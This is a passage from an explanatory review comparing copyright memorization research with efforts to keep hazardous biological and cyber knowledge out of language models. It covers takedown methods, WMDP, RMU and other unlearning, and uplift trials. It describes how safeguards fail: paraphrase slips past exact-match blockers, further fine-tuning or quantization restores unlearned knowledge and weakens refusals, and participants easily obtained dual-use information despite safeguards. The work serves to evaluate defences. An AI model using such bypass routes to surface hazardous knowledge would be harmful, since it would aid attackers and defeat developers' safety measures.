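Lawyers on both sides of copyright cases overreached when they cited privacy research. Carlini discusses a court filing that cited one of his papers as evidence that attempts to extract creative work from image generators had largely failed. According to the filing, researchers generated 175 million images and found only 109 that were copies or near-copies of training images, which is about one in 1.6 million. Carlini replies that the team started from 350,000 training images and made 500 attempts at each, so the right comparison is about one in 3,200. He doesn't want lawyers to rely on that figure either, because a search designed around copyright might have found a much higher rate.

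The plaintiffs in a case about GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, overreached when they cited a finding by Carlini and his colleagues that larger models memorize more. The court noted that the study wasn't exclusively about Copilot and didn't concern the plaintiffs' code. It was unpersuaded, and Carlini thinks it was right.

Haviv and colleagues object to a different step, the inference from memorization to infringement, arguing that the first is neither sufficient nor necessary for the second. A model may memorize phone numbers and other facts that no one owns, and it may reproduce a protected character without memorizing any particular picture. They also deny that a model is itself a copy of what it has memorized, a view that Cooper (2024) and the law professor James Grimmelmann defend and a German court has adopted. Haviv and colleagues say that an encrypted PDF of a book arguably isn't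 a copy of the book if nobody has the key, even though the file contains all the information. They want researchers to examine outputs instead, and to ask whether an output resembles protected expression, whether the resemblance persists across different prompts, and whether it would have arisen without access to the original.

Neither warning is about hazardous knowledge, but both apply to it. A recitation rate measures how much text a model reproduces, but someone worried about attacks needs to know about uplift. Cooper makes a similar distinction within copyright between extraction and market substitution, in which a copy is good enough to use instead of buying the original. Both uplift and market substitution depend on the alternatives people have, which a count of matching words doesn't measure.

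The encrypted PDF analogy is less useful for hazardous knowledge. A court can wait until someone produces an infringing copy and then decide who is liable, but a developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them if someone finds a way to extract the knowledge a year later. The developer therefore has reason to care about what the weights contain even when nobody can yet extract it.

It would also be a mistake to read too much into the warnings. Carlini tells lawyers to collect their own evidence, but he doesn't say they would get a different answer. Similarly, someone who asks whether a finding about novels holds for virology isn't claiming that it fails there.

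### The same weights

The obvious objection is that models store novels and virology papers in the same weights, and researchers use the same tools to try to remove them. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) applies three unlearning methods to the biology and cyber parts of WMDP and to the *Harry Potter* novels, in the same two small models. The failures are also similar, since further training can bring back both memorized text and supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge.

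This is a good reason to think copyright research is relevant to hazardous knowledge. If a method hides a novel in a model without removing it, a developer should suspect that the method also hides virology knowledge without removing it, and should have to show otherwise.

Knowing that a model's weights hold a novel doesn't settle what to remove, because the same weights also hold French grammar and long division. If a model forgets the novel, that doesn't show it could forget how to divide as easily. Running one method on both kinds of material shows only that the method can be run on both. Checking whether it worked is much easier for the novel, because the tester has the book. Even Cooper and Grimmelmann, who call the model a copy because of what it memorizes, say that much of what these models do is generalize from large amounts of data.

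Copyright and safety also each involve both problems. A model could learn what Mickey Mouse looks like from many different sources, just as it could learn high-school chemistry. The structure of a virus is a particular piece of data, closer to a page of a novel, so the extraction findings should apply to it with little change. How far they apply to hazardous knowledge in general depends on how much of the danger comes from particular documents rather than from skills a model could have learned almost anywhere, and none of this work measures that.

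## The case that making recovery harder is enough

Manufacturers rate a safe by how many minutes it holds out against someone with good tools, and a jeweller picks a rating to suit the stock and the distance to the police station. People who take the third position want to judge safeguards on language models the same way. They accept that the weights may still hold a novel or a laboratory method and that a determined person may extract it, but they ask whether doing so takes more effort than it is worth.

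If one attempt to extract the material costs *C* and succeeds with probability *q*, a success costs *C*/*q* on average. The safeguard is good enough against a particular person if *C*/*q* is more than the material is worth to them, or more than they would pay to get it elsewhere. Someone who wants a novel can buy it from a bookshop, but for hazardous knowledge it is much less clear what the alternative is or what it costs.

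### Taking a book down

Copyright owners are used to imperfect protection. When a studio asks a video site to remove a pirated film, somebody often uploads it again, and the studio sends another request. In *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) borrow the word "takedown" from that practice to mean anything a developer does after training to stop a model from producing text too similar to works on a list. Even a careful developer may need this, because a company that licenses posts from Reddit can't be sure that their writers had the right to everything they pasted in.

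The easiest method is to instruct the model not to reproduce books, articles or lyrics. Developers can put this instruction in the system prompt, a hidden text placed before every conversation. The method works only if the model follows the instruction.

Exact-match blocking checks each token before the model adds it. If the token would complete a run of tokens found in a protected work, the model has to use its next choice instead. An output filter makes a similar check on finished text. GitHub's Copilot, for instance, can compare a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with public code and hide the suggestion if they match or nearly match.

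A more elaborate method looks up the protected passage, calculates which tokens the model would be likely to produce if the passage were in its context, and lowers their probability. Developers can also add random noise to the model's choice of tokens. Unlike unlearning, none of these methods changes the model's weights.

Wei, Shi and colleagues compared eight takedown methods, four of them forms of unlearning. They fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on CNN news articles, then gave it the openings of 1,000 articles. They measured how closely its continuations matched the originals using eight measures of similarity, from the longest shared sequence of words to closeness in meaning. They also asked the model factual questions about the articles, because a good takedown should leave the facts available.

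The table gives some of the results. The win rate is the chance that a method avoided similarity better than another method picked at random, so it ranks the methods but doesn't show how much copying each one stopped. The facts score, out of 100, measures how much the model's answers overlapped with the correct ones.

| Method | Win rate | Facts from the protected articles |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.6% | 40.5 |
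| Instruction to the model | 54.1% | 33.4 |
| Exact-match blocking | 24.8% | 36.2 |
| Random noise | 28.9% | 3.3 |
| Looking up the passage and avoiding it | 41.7% | 40.5, or 5.7 when the method is active |
| Unlearning (the form with the highest win rate) | 66.2% | 28.3 |

Unlearning suppressed the articles best, but the model's score on the facts in them fell by almost a third, and its score on a general conversation test fell by about half. Looking up the passage nearly halved the model's speed. The plain instruction did surprisingly well for something that needs no extra resources. It was less impressive in a separate test with the article itself in the prompt, where it raised the win rate from 25% to 59% in the small model but only from 16% to 28% in one ten times the size. Some long copies also got past the instruction.

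These are old models, and a developer today would probably combine several methods. But the 2024 results show that a takedown has to trade off stopping the recitation, which would satisfy a publisher, against keeping the model useful, which the developer also wants.

### Copies that aren't exact

Exact-match blocking is designed to make copying impossible, but it barely did better than no protection at all. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) had already found the reason in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. They built a blocker that guarantees the model will never output a sequence of a set length from the protected text. The blocker worked as designed, but the model still produced text that a reader would take for a copy.

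When the blocker rules out the memorized token, the model moves to its next most probable one, which is often the same word misspelled, a different punctuation mark or a close synonym. The model can then return to the memorized text. This can happen even when nobody is trying to evade the blocker. Copilot's filter also missed copies with superficial changes. When Ippolito and colleagues counted near copies in the output of unprotected models, they found up to twice as much memorization as a count of exact copies had shown, though they warn that their similarity threshold is rough and could err in either direction.

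This matters more for technical content, because a laboratory method remains just as useful when paraphrased, while a novel loses some of what people buy it for. A blocker could stop a model from copying any line of a manual word for word and still let it give the whole procedure. The main exceptions are strings such as passwords, where one wrong character makes the copy useless.

Some newer methods depend even more on the material being a particular text. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes one that combines two models and favours words to which both assign a high probability. The method assumes that the developer can divide the copyrighted works between the two models' training data so that only one model memorizes any given book. A developer could do that with a list of novels, but both models would learn a subject that thousands of documents explain.

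*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) presents a method that aims to suppress memorized text with less damage to the model's other abilities. It compares the model with a reference model that has had less exposure to the text. If the training data include "Alice's phone number is" followed by a number, both models can predict the word "is", but only the model that memorized the sentence can predict the digits. The method uses such differences to learn which patterns of internal activity accompany recitation, then intervenes only when those patterns appear. It suppressed memorized text about as well as strong existing methods, with 10 to 100 times less computation than those that rely on lengthy optimisation. This makes takedown easier, but the method would probably work less well on a widely taught subject, because any competent reference model would know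 the subject too.

Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *CopyShield*, tested retelling as well as recitation. They trained two small open-weight models on five out-of-copyright novels, including *Dracula* and *Moby-Dick*, until the models could recite parts of them. They then gave each model 200 opening passages, 200 requests to describe events in the books, and 200 short factual questions. A good safeguard would stop the model from continuing the passages or closely retelling the events, but still let it answer the factual questions.

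Without protection, the Llama model recited on average about 26% of the text that followed each opening. The three safeguards failed in quite different ways:

- The first used a second model trained on the novels and made the words it favoured less likely. This left the answers readable, but the main model still recited about 19% of the text.
- Fine-tuning the model to prefer refusals over copied text cut recitation to 0.2%. It also made 58% of the answers to factual questions degenerate, mostly into repetition, compared with 8% before. In the other model, from Mistral, the figure was only 10% to 14%.
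- A classifier that read the model's internal activity and stepped in before it answered cut recitation to about 3%. But it blocked 84% of the requests to describe events and 16% of the factual questions that the model should have answered.

None of the protections dealt with retelling in a targeted way. An automatic check flagged 10 of the 200 retellings from the unprotected Llama model, 11 after the fine-tuning, and one with the classifier. The classifier's figure was low because it refused most requests. Of the 32 it let through, one produced a flagged answer, which is close to the rate without protection. The automatic check may also have missed many risky retellings, since human readers thought 48% of a sample from the unprotected model posed a copyright risk.

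Alshehyari and colleagues used ordinary questions, so they didn't test deliberate attempts to get past a safeguard. Even so, their results raise doubts about using these methods for hazardous knowledge. The methods can make recitation rarer, with drawbacks, but developers would need to stop models from paraphrasing technical material.

### The price of a book

A safeguard that can be bypassed may still be enough if bypassing it costs too much. Cooper makes this point about *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a study in which fine-tuned models recited long passages from books. The study presents its results as relevant to market substitution, in which copies replace sales, but Cooper replies that it doesn't report what the experiments cost.

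His own estimate of the cost for GPT-4o, one of their three models, is about $11,500, or around $140 a book. The researchers tested it on 81 books and generated 100 answers for every excerpt, so the model produced roughly 8,100 books' worth of text, or 810 million tokens. Those tokens and the prompts account for nearly all of the total, and fine-tuning adds only about $300.

For that money, a reader gets scattered fragments of the book mixed with text the model made up. The reader would also need a copy of the book to write the prompts and to tell which fragments were real. A new paperback costs perhaps $15. By the test at the start of this section, the safeguard on GPT-4o was good enough against people who just wanted to read the novel, even though the model still recited parts of it.

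The figure is the price of a research procedure designed to measure memorization across whole books, so it shouldn't be generalized too far. Someone who wanted a single passage would pay much less, and extracting *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B again would cost very little. Cost protects only some books in some models, and someone has to check which ones it protects.

Hazardous knowledge has no retail price to compare with the cost of extracting it from a model. The alternatives are textbooks, published papers, a university course or an experienced colleague, and they require very different amounts of effort and ability. Someone planning an attack may also value success so highly that no realistic difficulty in extracting the knowledge would deter them. The safeguard then helps only if the model offers something they couldn't get as easily without the model. Uplift is the measure of that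 advantage.

### How much models help a novice

Early studies found little uplift from AI models. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review an OpenAI test with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage over the internet, too small to rule out chance. An exercise by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that people made with and without a model. Measured uplift rose as models improved. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts that found no significant uplift from Claude 3, and a later trial that found uplift of 1.7 times for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.5 times for Claude Opus 4.

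Two larger studies from February 2026 seem to conflict. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had access to several leading models and others only to the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with results from experts, novices with models beat experts without them, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

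The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the participants weren't getting everything they could out of the models. And 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. This is evidence against the third position, at least for those models in 2025.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a real laboratory to complete tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. They received safety training but no scientific instruction. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%),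 compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. The group with models did get further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, but the plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that models made success less likely. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source.

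If the models helped so little because participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing something, better models might not change the result much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' chats and notebooks to find out whether this was the reason. They looked at one task that began with a planning step on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as getting that step right, but only 29 went into their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded. This success rate of up to 41% for the practical part makes the hands-on barrier look a good deal lower than the original count suggested.

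Those 29 may have been the most capable participants, so the others might not have done as well even with the right plan. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the models had given a lot of wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue more generally that a lack of laboratory experience is a poor safeguard, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills.

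Progress on the computer-based part of the work is easier to see. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) found that every AI agent they tested beat the median expert on three biology tasks. They measured the agents' own abilities, not how much the agents help a person, but their finding makes the 2025 laboratory result a weak guide to what a novice could do with a model now.

Uplift also depends on who is asking. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. An organised group can share skills and equipment that someone working alone doesn't have. A safeguard that is too much trouble for a novice to get around may therefore barely slow a trained team, and most of the trials provide little evidence about trained teams.

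### When one success is enough

Opponents of the third position object that it works for copyright because copyright mistakes are tolerable. If a model recites a novel to a few hundred people, the publisher loses some sales and can sue to recover the loss. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, over pirated copies it had downloaded. A company that hosts its own model can also add the novel to a filter the next day. But money can't undo a serious biological attack, and a developer can't add a filter to copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

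Suppose a safeguard stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts, and 1,000 people each try once. On average, one will succeed. No publisher would worry about one free copy of a novel, but with dangerous knowledge the concern is that anyone succeeds at all, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%.

That calculation treats each attempt as separate, which overstates the protection for an open-weight model, because one team can share an unprotected copy with everyone else. The protection then depends almost entirely on how difficult the attack is for the most capable person willing to share the result, rather than on the average difficulty.

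Someone who gets dangerous information out of a model still has to carry out the attack. Most people in the laboratory trial failed even though they had unrestricted access to the models and weren't trying to make a weapon or avoid attention. Safeguards can also reduce risk by deterring attempts. If each person independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a safeguard tiresome enough to cut the number who try from 1,000 to ten lowers the chance of at least one success from 63% to about 1%. Partial protection can therefore help a lot, provided that the people it deters can't just wait for someone else to recover the information.

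Developers of open-weight models often argue instead from marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies this reasoning to the company's first open-weight model, which has about 500 billion weights. The company compared Beam with a dozen other open models and rated its risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. The company defines "Limited" to mean that the model doesn't materially help attackers over defenders or materially expand the threats that comparable open-weight models already pose.

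This argument is hard to dispute for a single release decision. If people can already download an equally capable model, holding back another one protects almost nobody. The decision also doesn't have to depend on Beam's refusals. That matters because Beam answered about one in nine harmful requests in Reflection AI's own tests, and fine-tuning can weaken refusals further.

The reasoning works less well over a series of decisions. If each developer releases a model slightly more capable than the last, each can accurately report a small marginal risk, but the total can still become large. A small marginal risk also doesn't show that the existing level is acceptable, just as one pirated copy online doesn't excuse the next. The argument also depends on a current measure of uplift, but the largest laboratory trial used models from mid-2025.

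### What courts and regulators ask for

US courts haven't asked for perfect safeguards against copying. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled in cases against Anthropic and Meta that training on books was fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. In the Anthropic case, Judge William Alsup noted that the company had placed software between the model and its users to block infringing text. The plaintiffs didn't claim that any such text had reached users, and Alsup said the case would have been different if it had. In the Meta case, as Cooper recounts, Judge Vince Chhabria said that harm to the market for the books could count against fair use, but that the plaintiffs hadn't shown such harm. Both rulings fit the third position fairly well, since they consider what text reaches users and how it affects sales.

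In November 2025, a Munich court took a stricter view, holding that song lyrics memorized in OpenAI's models were themselves copies. If that is right, making the lyrics harder to extract isn't enough, because the infringing copy is still in the weights.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its copyright chapter, signatories agree to adopt "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards against infringing outputs and to forbid infringement in their terms of use. Developers of open-source models can put that prohibition in the documentation.

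The code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its listed risks include biological weapons and cyber attacks. It lets developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so it doesn't demand perfection either. But it calls for safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and for developers to take account of how they release the model. A company that hosts its model can point to filters and account checks, but one that publishes the weights has to show that its safeguards still work when an attacker has the whole model and unlimited time.

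## Whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it

Unlearning offers more than any other post-training safeguard to a developer who plans to publish a model's weights. If it really removes the knowledge, people who download the model can't recover it. Researchers have tried much the same unlearning methods on novels and on hazardous science, sometimes in the same paper, so unlearning is the most direct test of whether the copyright findings apply to hazardous knowledge.

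### A public test of hazardous knowledge

Researchers who try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model need a way to test whether it is gone. Until 2024, AI companies mostly ran private tests on their own models, and each test covered a few specific routes to an attack. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, released a public set of 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cyber security and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gets about 25% right. The set cost more than $200,000 to develop.

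Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions. For each field, they set out the stages of a possible attack, then asked what an attacker would need to know to carry them out. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

A public list of dangerous questions with the right answers marked could help an attacker. The question writers therefore left out the dangerous material and asked about closely related material, such as earlier steps, neighbouring topics or single components. Experts flagged anything they thought sensitive, and the team removed it. Two more experts then reviewed each biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped the team check the set against US export rules.

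That leaves some doubt about how well the public questions measure the really dangerous knowledge. To find out, the team held back 122 sensitive biology questions and privately tested one small model on them. The model scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public test is a reasonable stand-in for the private one, at least for that model.

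WMDP measures how much hazardous knowledge a model has and gives researchers a common target for unlearning. Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. They are more cautious about high scores, because a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a plan. Whether they are right about low scores depends a good deal on why a model scored low.

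### How RMU works

The same paper introduced an unlearning method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). When a model processes text, each layer of its network turns every token into a long list of numbers and passes it to the next layer. These lists are the model's internal representations. RMU interferes with these representations, whereas many unlearning methods train the model to give different answers.

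It starts with two copies of the model, one frozen and one that training will change, and a random direction **u** that stays the same throughout. The changing copy reads text about the hazardous subject, and training adjusts its weights so that its representations at one layer move towards a large multiple of **u**. It also reads ordinary text, and there the training keeps its representations close to those of the frozen copy. Each aim has its own loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

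*L*<sub>forget</sub> = the average of ‖*h*<sub>new</sub>(*t*) − *c***u**‖² over the tokens *t* of the hazardous text

*L*<sub>retain</sub> = the average of ‖*h*<sub>new</sub>(*t*) − *h*<sub>old</sub>(*t*)‖² over the tokens *t* of the ordinary text

*L* = *L*<sub>forget</sub> + *α* *L*<sub>retain</sub>

Here *h*<sub>new</sub>(*t*) and *h*<sub>old</sub>(*t*) are the representations of a token in the changing and frozen copies of the model, and the double bars with the square denote squared distance. The number *c* sets how far training pushes the representations of hazardous text, and *α* sets how much weight it gives to keeping other representations unchanged. After training, the later layers receive something close to noise when the text is about pathogens, and roughly what they received before when it is about cooking.

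An earlier version of RMU pushed the model's representations in a direction meant to resemble those of a novice. The team then found that the direction made no difference, and that the effect came from making the numbers in those representations much larger. This is an early hint that RMU interferes with the model's use of the knowledge more than it erases it.

The original results looked very good, though newer models have long since surpassed the ones tested. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU. MMLU is a standard test of general knowledge across many school and university subjects.

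| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The drop in MMLU is small when averaged over dozens of subjects, but severe in two of them. Yi's score on virology fell from 57.2% to 22.3%, which is below guessing, and its score on computer security fell from 84% to 46%. College biology lost only about five points. The ordinary text came from Wikipedia, so nothing in the training marked introductory virology as knowledge to keep. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability.

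The researchers also looked for knowledge that RMU might have left behind. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity picked the right answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated search for wordings that get past refusals succeeded quickly on the original Yi model, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after seven hours. However, that search covered only one question from each field.

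The researchers conceded that RMU, which changes only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". When they fine-tuned an unlearned model on cyber material, its cyber score came back. They had designed RMU for companies that host their own models, because those companies can always apply unlearning as the last step before offering a model to users. They left the problem of relearning in models with published weights to others.

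### Making a model forget Harry Potter

Copyright researchers had started a few months earlier. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 forget J. K. Rowling's novels, which it had learned in pretraining.

The simplest approach is gradient ascent, which runs training backwards by penalising the model whenever it correctly predicts the next word of the books. The paper explains why this works badly here. If Harry introduces himself with "my name is", penalising the word "Harry" mostly damages the model's general ability to complete introductions. If the model is almost certain to predict "Ron" in a sentence about Harry's best friends, making "Ron" less likely just makes "Hermione" the most likely word. The training needs a replacement word, ideally the one a model would predict if it had never been trained on the books.

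The two researchers estimated that word by combining two methods. They trained a copy of the model further on the novels and lowered the score of any word that became more likely as a result. They also had GPT-4 list about 1,500 distinctive names and phrases with generic substitutes, such as "Skyball" for Quidditch, and recorded the model's predictions on the text with these substitutes in place. Then they fine-tuned the model on the real text, using these generic predictions as the right answers. The fine-tuning took about one hour on a single specialised chip, compared with 184,000 chip-hours for pretraining.

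After unlearning, the model generated text in which Harry Potter's two best friends were a talking cat and a dragon. Its familiarity score over 300 prompts fell from 0.290 to 0.007, and none of its scores on seven standard ability tests dropped by more than three points. It still listed Hogwarts when prompted for famous fictional schools. Eldan and Russinovich suspected that determined testers would find more remaining knowledge, and published the model so that people could look for it.

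*The Boy Who Survived* (2024) replied that the Harry Potter books were harder to remove than the original paper had reported. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) found that the model readily gave facts about the characters when asked in a different form. Ye and colleagues later found much the same with facts about famous people.

Eldan and Russinovich also warn in the 2023 paper that their method may not work on textbooks and other non-fiction. The novels are full of invented names, which gave the training specific terms to target. Non-fiction has fewer such names and consists largely of ideas. Eldan and Russinovich raised this doubt about the best-known copyright experiment roughly five months before the creation of WMDP, which covers the same kind of material.

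### Recitation and knowledge, scored separately

The familiarity score in the Harry Potter experiment mixes recitation of the books with knowledge of the story. The *MUSE* benchmark (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measures these separately, each on a scale from 0 to 100. One score measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the real text, and another how closely its answers to questions about the text match the correct ones.

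*MUSE* also checks whether an outsider can tell that the model was trained on the text, whether the model keeps its other abilities, and whether it still keeps them when removal requests are large or come one after another.

The benchmark also compares unlearned models with a model that never saw the text to be removed. The researchers began with models that had not seen the material, either recent BBC news articles or the *Harry Potter* novels. They trained one version on the text to be removed and some related text to be kept, and another only on the text to be kept. The second version serves as the gold standard. For the news articles, it scored 20.8 for recitation and 33.1 for knowledge because a model can guess some of the words and answers, so a score of zero after unlearning would be suspicious.

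Eight unlearning methods had very mixed results. Plain gradient ascent brought the model's scores for recitation and knowledge to zero, but only because it broke the model, which also scored zero on the related material it should have kept.

In other results, recitation fell much more than knowledge. One method, which treats the unwanted text as a dispreferred answer while also training on the text to be kept, cut the recitation score on the news articles from 58.4 to 1.2, but the knowledge score only from 63.9 to 54.6. On the novels, a simplified version of the 2023 Harry Potter method cut recitation from 99.8 to 18.0, close to the 14.3 of a model never trained on them, but knowledge only from 59.4 to 55.7. The same method reduced both scores on the news articles, so it doesn't always produce this gap.

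The models also got worse at everything else as the amount of news to be removed grew from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and worse again with each new removal request. The literature of a scientific field is far larger than 3.3 million tokens.

| | What it tries to remove | What the test asks for | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter experiment (Eldan and Russinovich) | Whatever Llama 2 had learned about the novels | Completions of 300 prompts about the story | No sign of familiarity, with general ability intact |
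| *MUSE* (Lee and colleagues) | Particular news articles or the *Harry Potter* novels | Continuations of passages, and answers to questions about them | Scores close to those of a model that never trained on the text |
| WMDP (Li and colleagues) | Knowledge useful for attacks, whatever its source | A choice among four answers | Accuracy near 25%, with general ability intact |

WMDP has no comparison model like the one in *MUSE*. A model trained only on ordinary biology would probably score somewhat above the 25% expected from guessing, because some of the questions are close to standard coursework. Nobody knows what it would score, so it isn't clear that 25% is the right target. A method that reaches 25% may have removed too much, or trained the model to fail the test.

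### Both kinds of material come back

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested the same five unlearning methods on hazardous knowledge and on *Harry Potter*. They then gave the unlearned models a limited amount of further training on text that did not contain the test answers. Any answers that returned had therefore most likely been in the weights all along, rather than being learned again from the new text.

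The test of hazardous knowledge used 70 WMDP questions with the four options removed, so that the model had to write its own answers. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10. Zephyr 7B averaged 5.92 before unlearning, 1.27 after gradient ascent, and 6.2 after the further training. With the other four unlearning methods, the average fell to between 1.06 and 2.19, then recovered to between 4.97 and 6.14. A second model showed the same pattern.

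In a test on *Harry Potter*, a Llama 2 model had to continue 15 passages it had memorized. The overlap between its continuations and the real text, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.84 before unlearning, 0.19 after unlearning with gradient ascent, and 0.78 after further training. With the other four unlearning methods, the overlap fell to 0.23 or below, then rose to between 0.44 and 0.72 after further training.

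Somewhat oddly, Zephyr ended up with a better rating than it started with. The original model may have refused some of the questions, and further training can weaken refusals as well as restore knowledge. The rating also reflects how well an answer seems to address the question, and GPT-4 could not check whether the answer would work in a laboratory. The experiment is good evidence that unlearning had hidden some knowledge, but weaker evidence of how useful that knowledge was.

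Hu and colleagues think the material comes back because unlearning makes particular words less probable but leaves the associations between them. They tested this with lists of common first names. After unlearning, a pair of names that had appeared together once in the lists never returned, while a pair that had appeared together seven times returned every time after the longest further training. Repetition seems to make material harder to unlearn, just as it makes text more likely to be memorized.

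Tests with names from *Harry Potter* and with invented authors recovered the hidden names more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often as the unlearning went further. That gives some support to using unlearning only to make recovery harder, although the *MUSE* results suggest that pushing it far enough will damage the rest of the model.

After RMU, the model's multiple-choice score recovered easily, but Hu and colleagues couldn't effectively get it to complete sentences about the hazardous material. RMU may block written completions better than multiple-choice answers, or a different attempt might have succeeded. Either way, whether the knowledge seemed to have returned depended on the form of the test, and multiple-choice scores have other problems.

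Common unlearning methods failed on one newer model even before anyone tried to undo them. Hu and colleagues suspect they failed because the unlearning used academic articles, while the model was built to answer questions. A publisher faces a smaller mismatch, because it will test for the same text it wants removed.

### What rounding does to unlearning

Unlearning can also come undone when nobody is trying to reverse it. People routinely compress models so that they run on cheaper hardware, usually by rounding each weight to one of a small number of values. This is called quantization. *QUAIL* (2026) sets out why it can cancel unlearning. With *N* bits for each weight, the gap between neighbouring values is

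Δ = (*w*<sub>max</sub> − *w*<sub>min</sub>) / 2<sup>*N*</sup>

and each weight *w* moves to the nearest of them. Suppose the weights run from −1 to 1 and the developer uses 4 bits. Then Δ is 0.125, and a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.25. If unlearning had nudged that weight to 0.31, it would become 0.25 as well. When this happens to most of the weights, the compressed model is almost the same as if no unlearning had taken place.

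*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) found that common unlearning methods made changes 47 to 828 times smaller than the gap. It cites an earlier paper by Zhiwei Zhang and others in which 4-bit compression recovered up to 83% of what the model had supposedly lost.

Their own tests show a smaller effect than this suggests. Gradient ascent cut the WMDP biology score of Llama 3.1 8B from 76.3% to 26.0%, and compression raised it again to 31.0%. By then the model's MMLU score had fallen from 60.3% to 23.5%, so it was of little use. The largest rebound in their main results was about 13 points, for Qwen 3 on cyber questions. In several cases compression changed nothing or lowered the score slightly. On *Harry Potter*, no method's score rose by more than 1.2 points, but there was almost nothing to remove from Qwen, which had scored only 2.4 out of 100 before any unlearning.

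Sadhu and colleagues propose a method that finds the part of the network most responsible for the hazardous answers, changes only that part, and makes each change large enough to survive rounding. The method lowered Llama's biology score to 43.0%, and compression lowered it further to 39.0%, with only a small loss on MMLU. The forgetting therefore survived compression, but it was incomplete, because 39% is still well above guessing.

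They also suggest checking the model's internals as well as its answers. After unlearning, they measure again how much the part of the network responsible for the knowledge contributes. A score near 0 means that part works as before, and a score around 1 means its contribution has collapsed. A method that mainly redirects the model's internal activity scored 0.04 on biology, even though the model answered fewer questions correctly. Their own method scored 1.14. The measure looks useful for catching suppression, but a high score doesn't prove removal, since another method scored 1.43 while ruining the model's general knowledge.

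Other methods hold up fairly well under compression. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its forgetting mostly survived on both *MUSE* and WMDP, with some loss of general ability at 4 bits. When the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) was tested on *MUSE*, compression raised the knowledge score for the news articles by 9.4 points to 28.8 and lowered the score for the novels by 5.4. The news score was still below the 33.1 of the *MUSE* model that never saw the articles. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reduced the return of forgotten material by training the model to tolerate small changes to about 0.1% of its weights.

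Developers therefore seem able to fix the compression flaw, for both novels and hazardous knowledge. Fixing it doesn't show whether the weights still hold the knowledge, because a change large or well placed enough to survive rounding could also just suppress the answer.

### A low score with nothing removed

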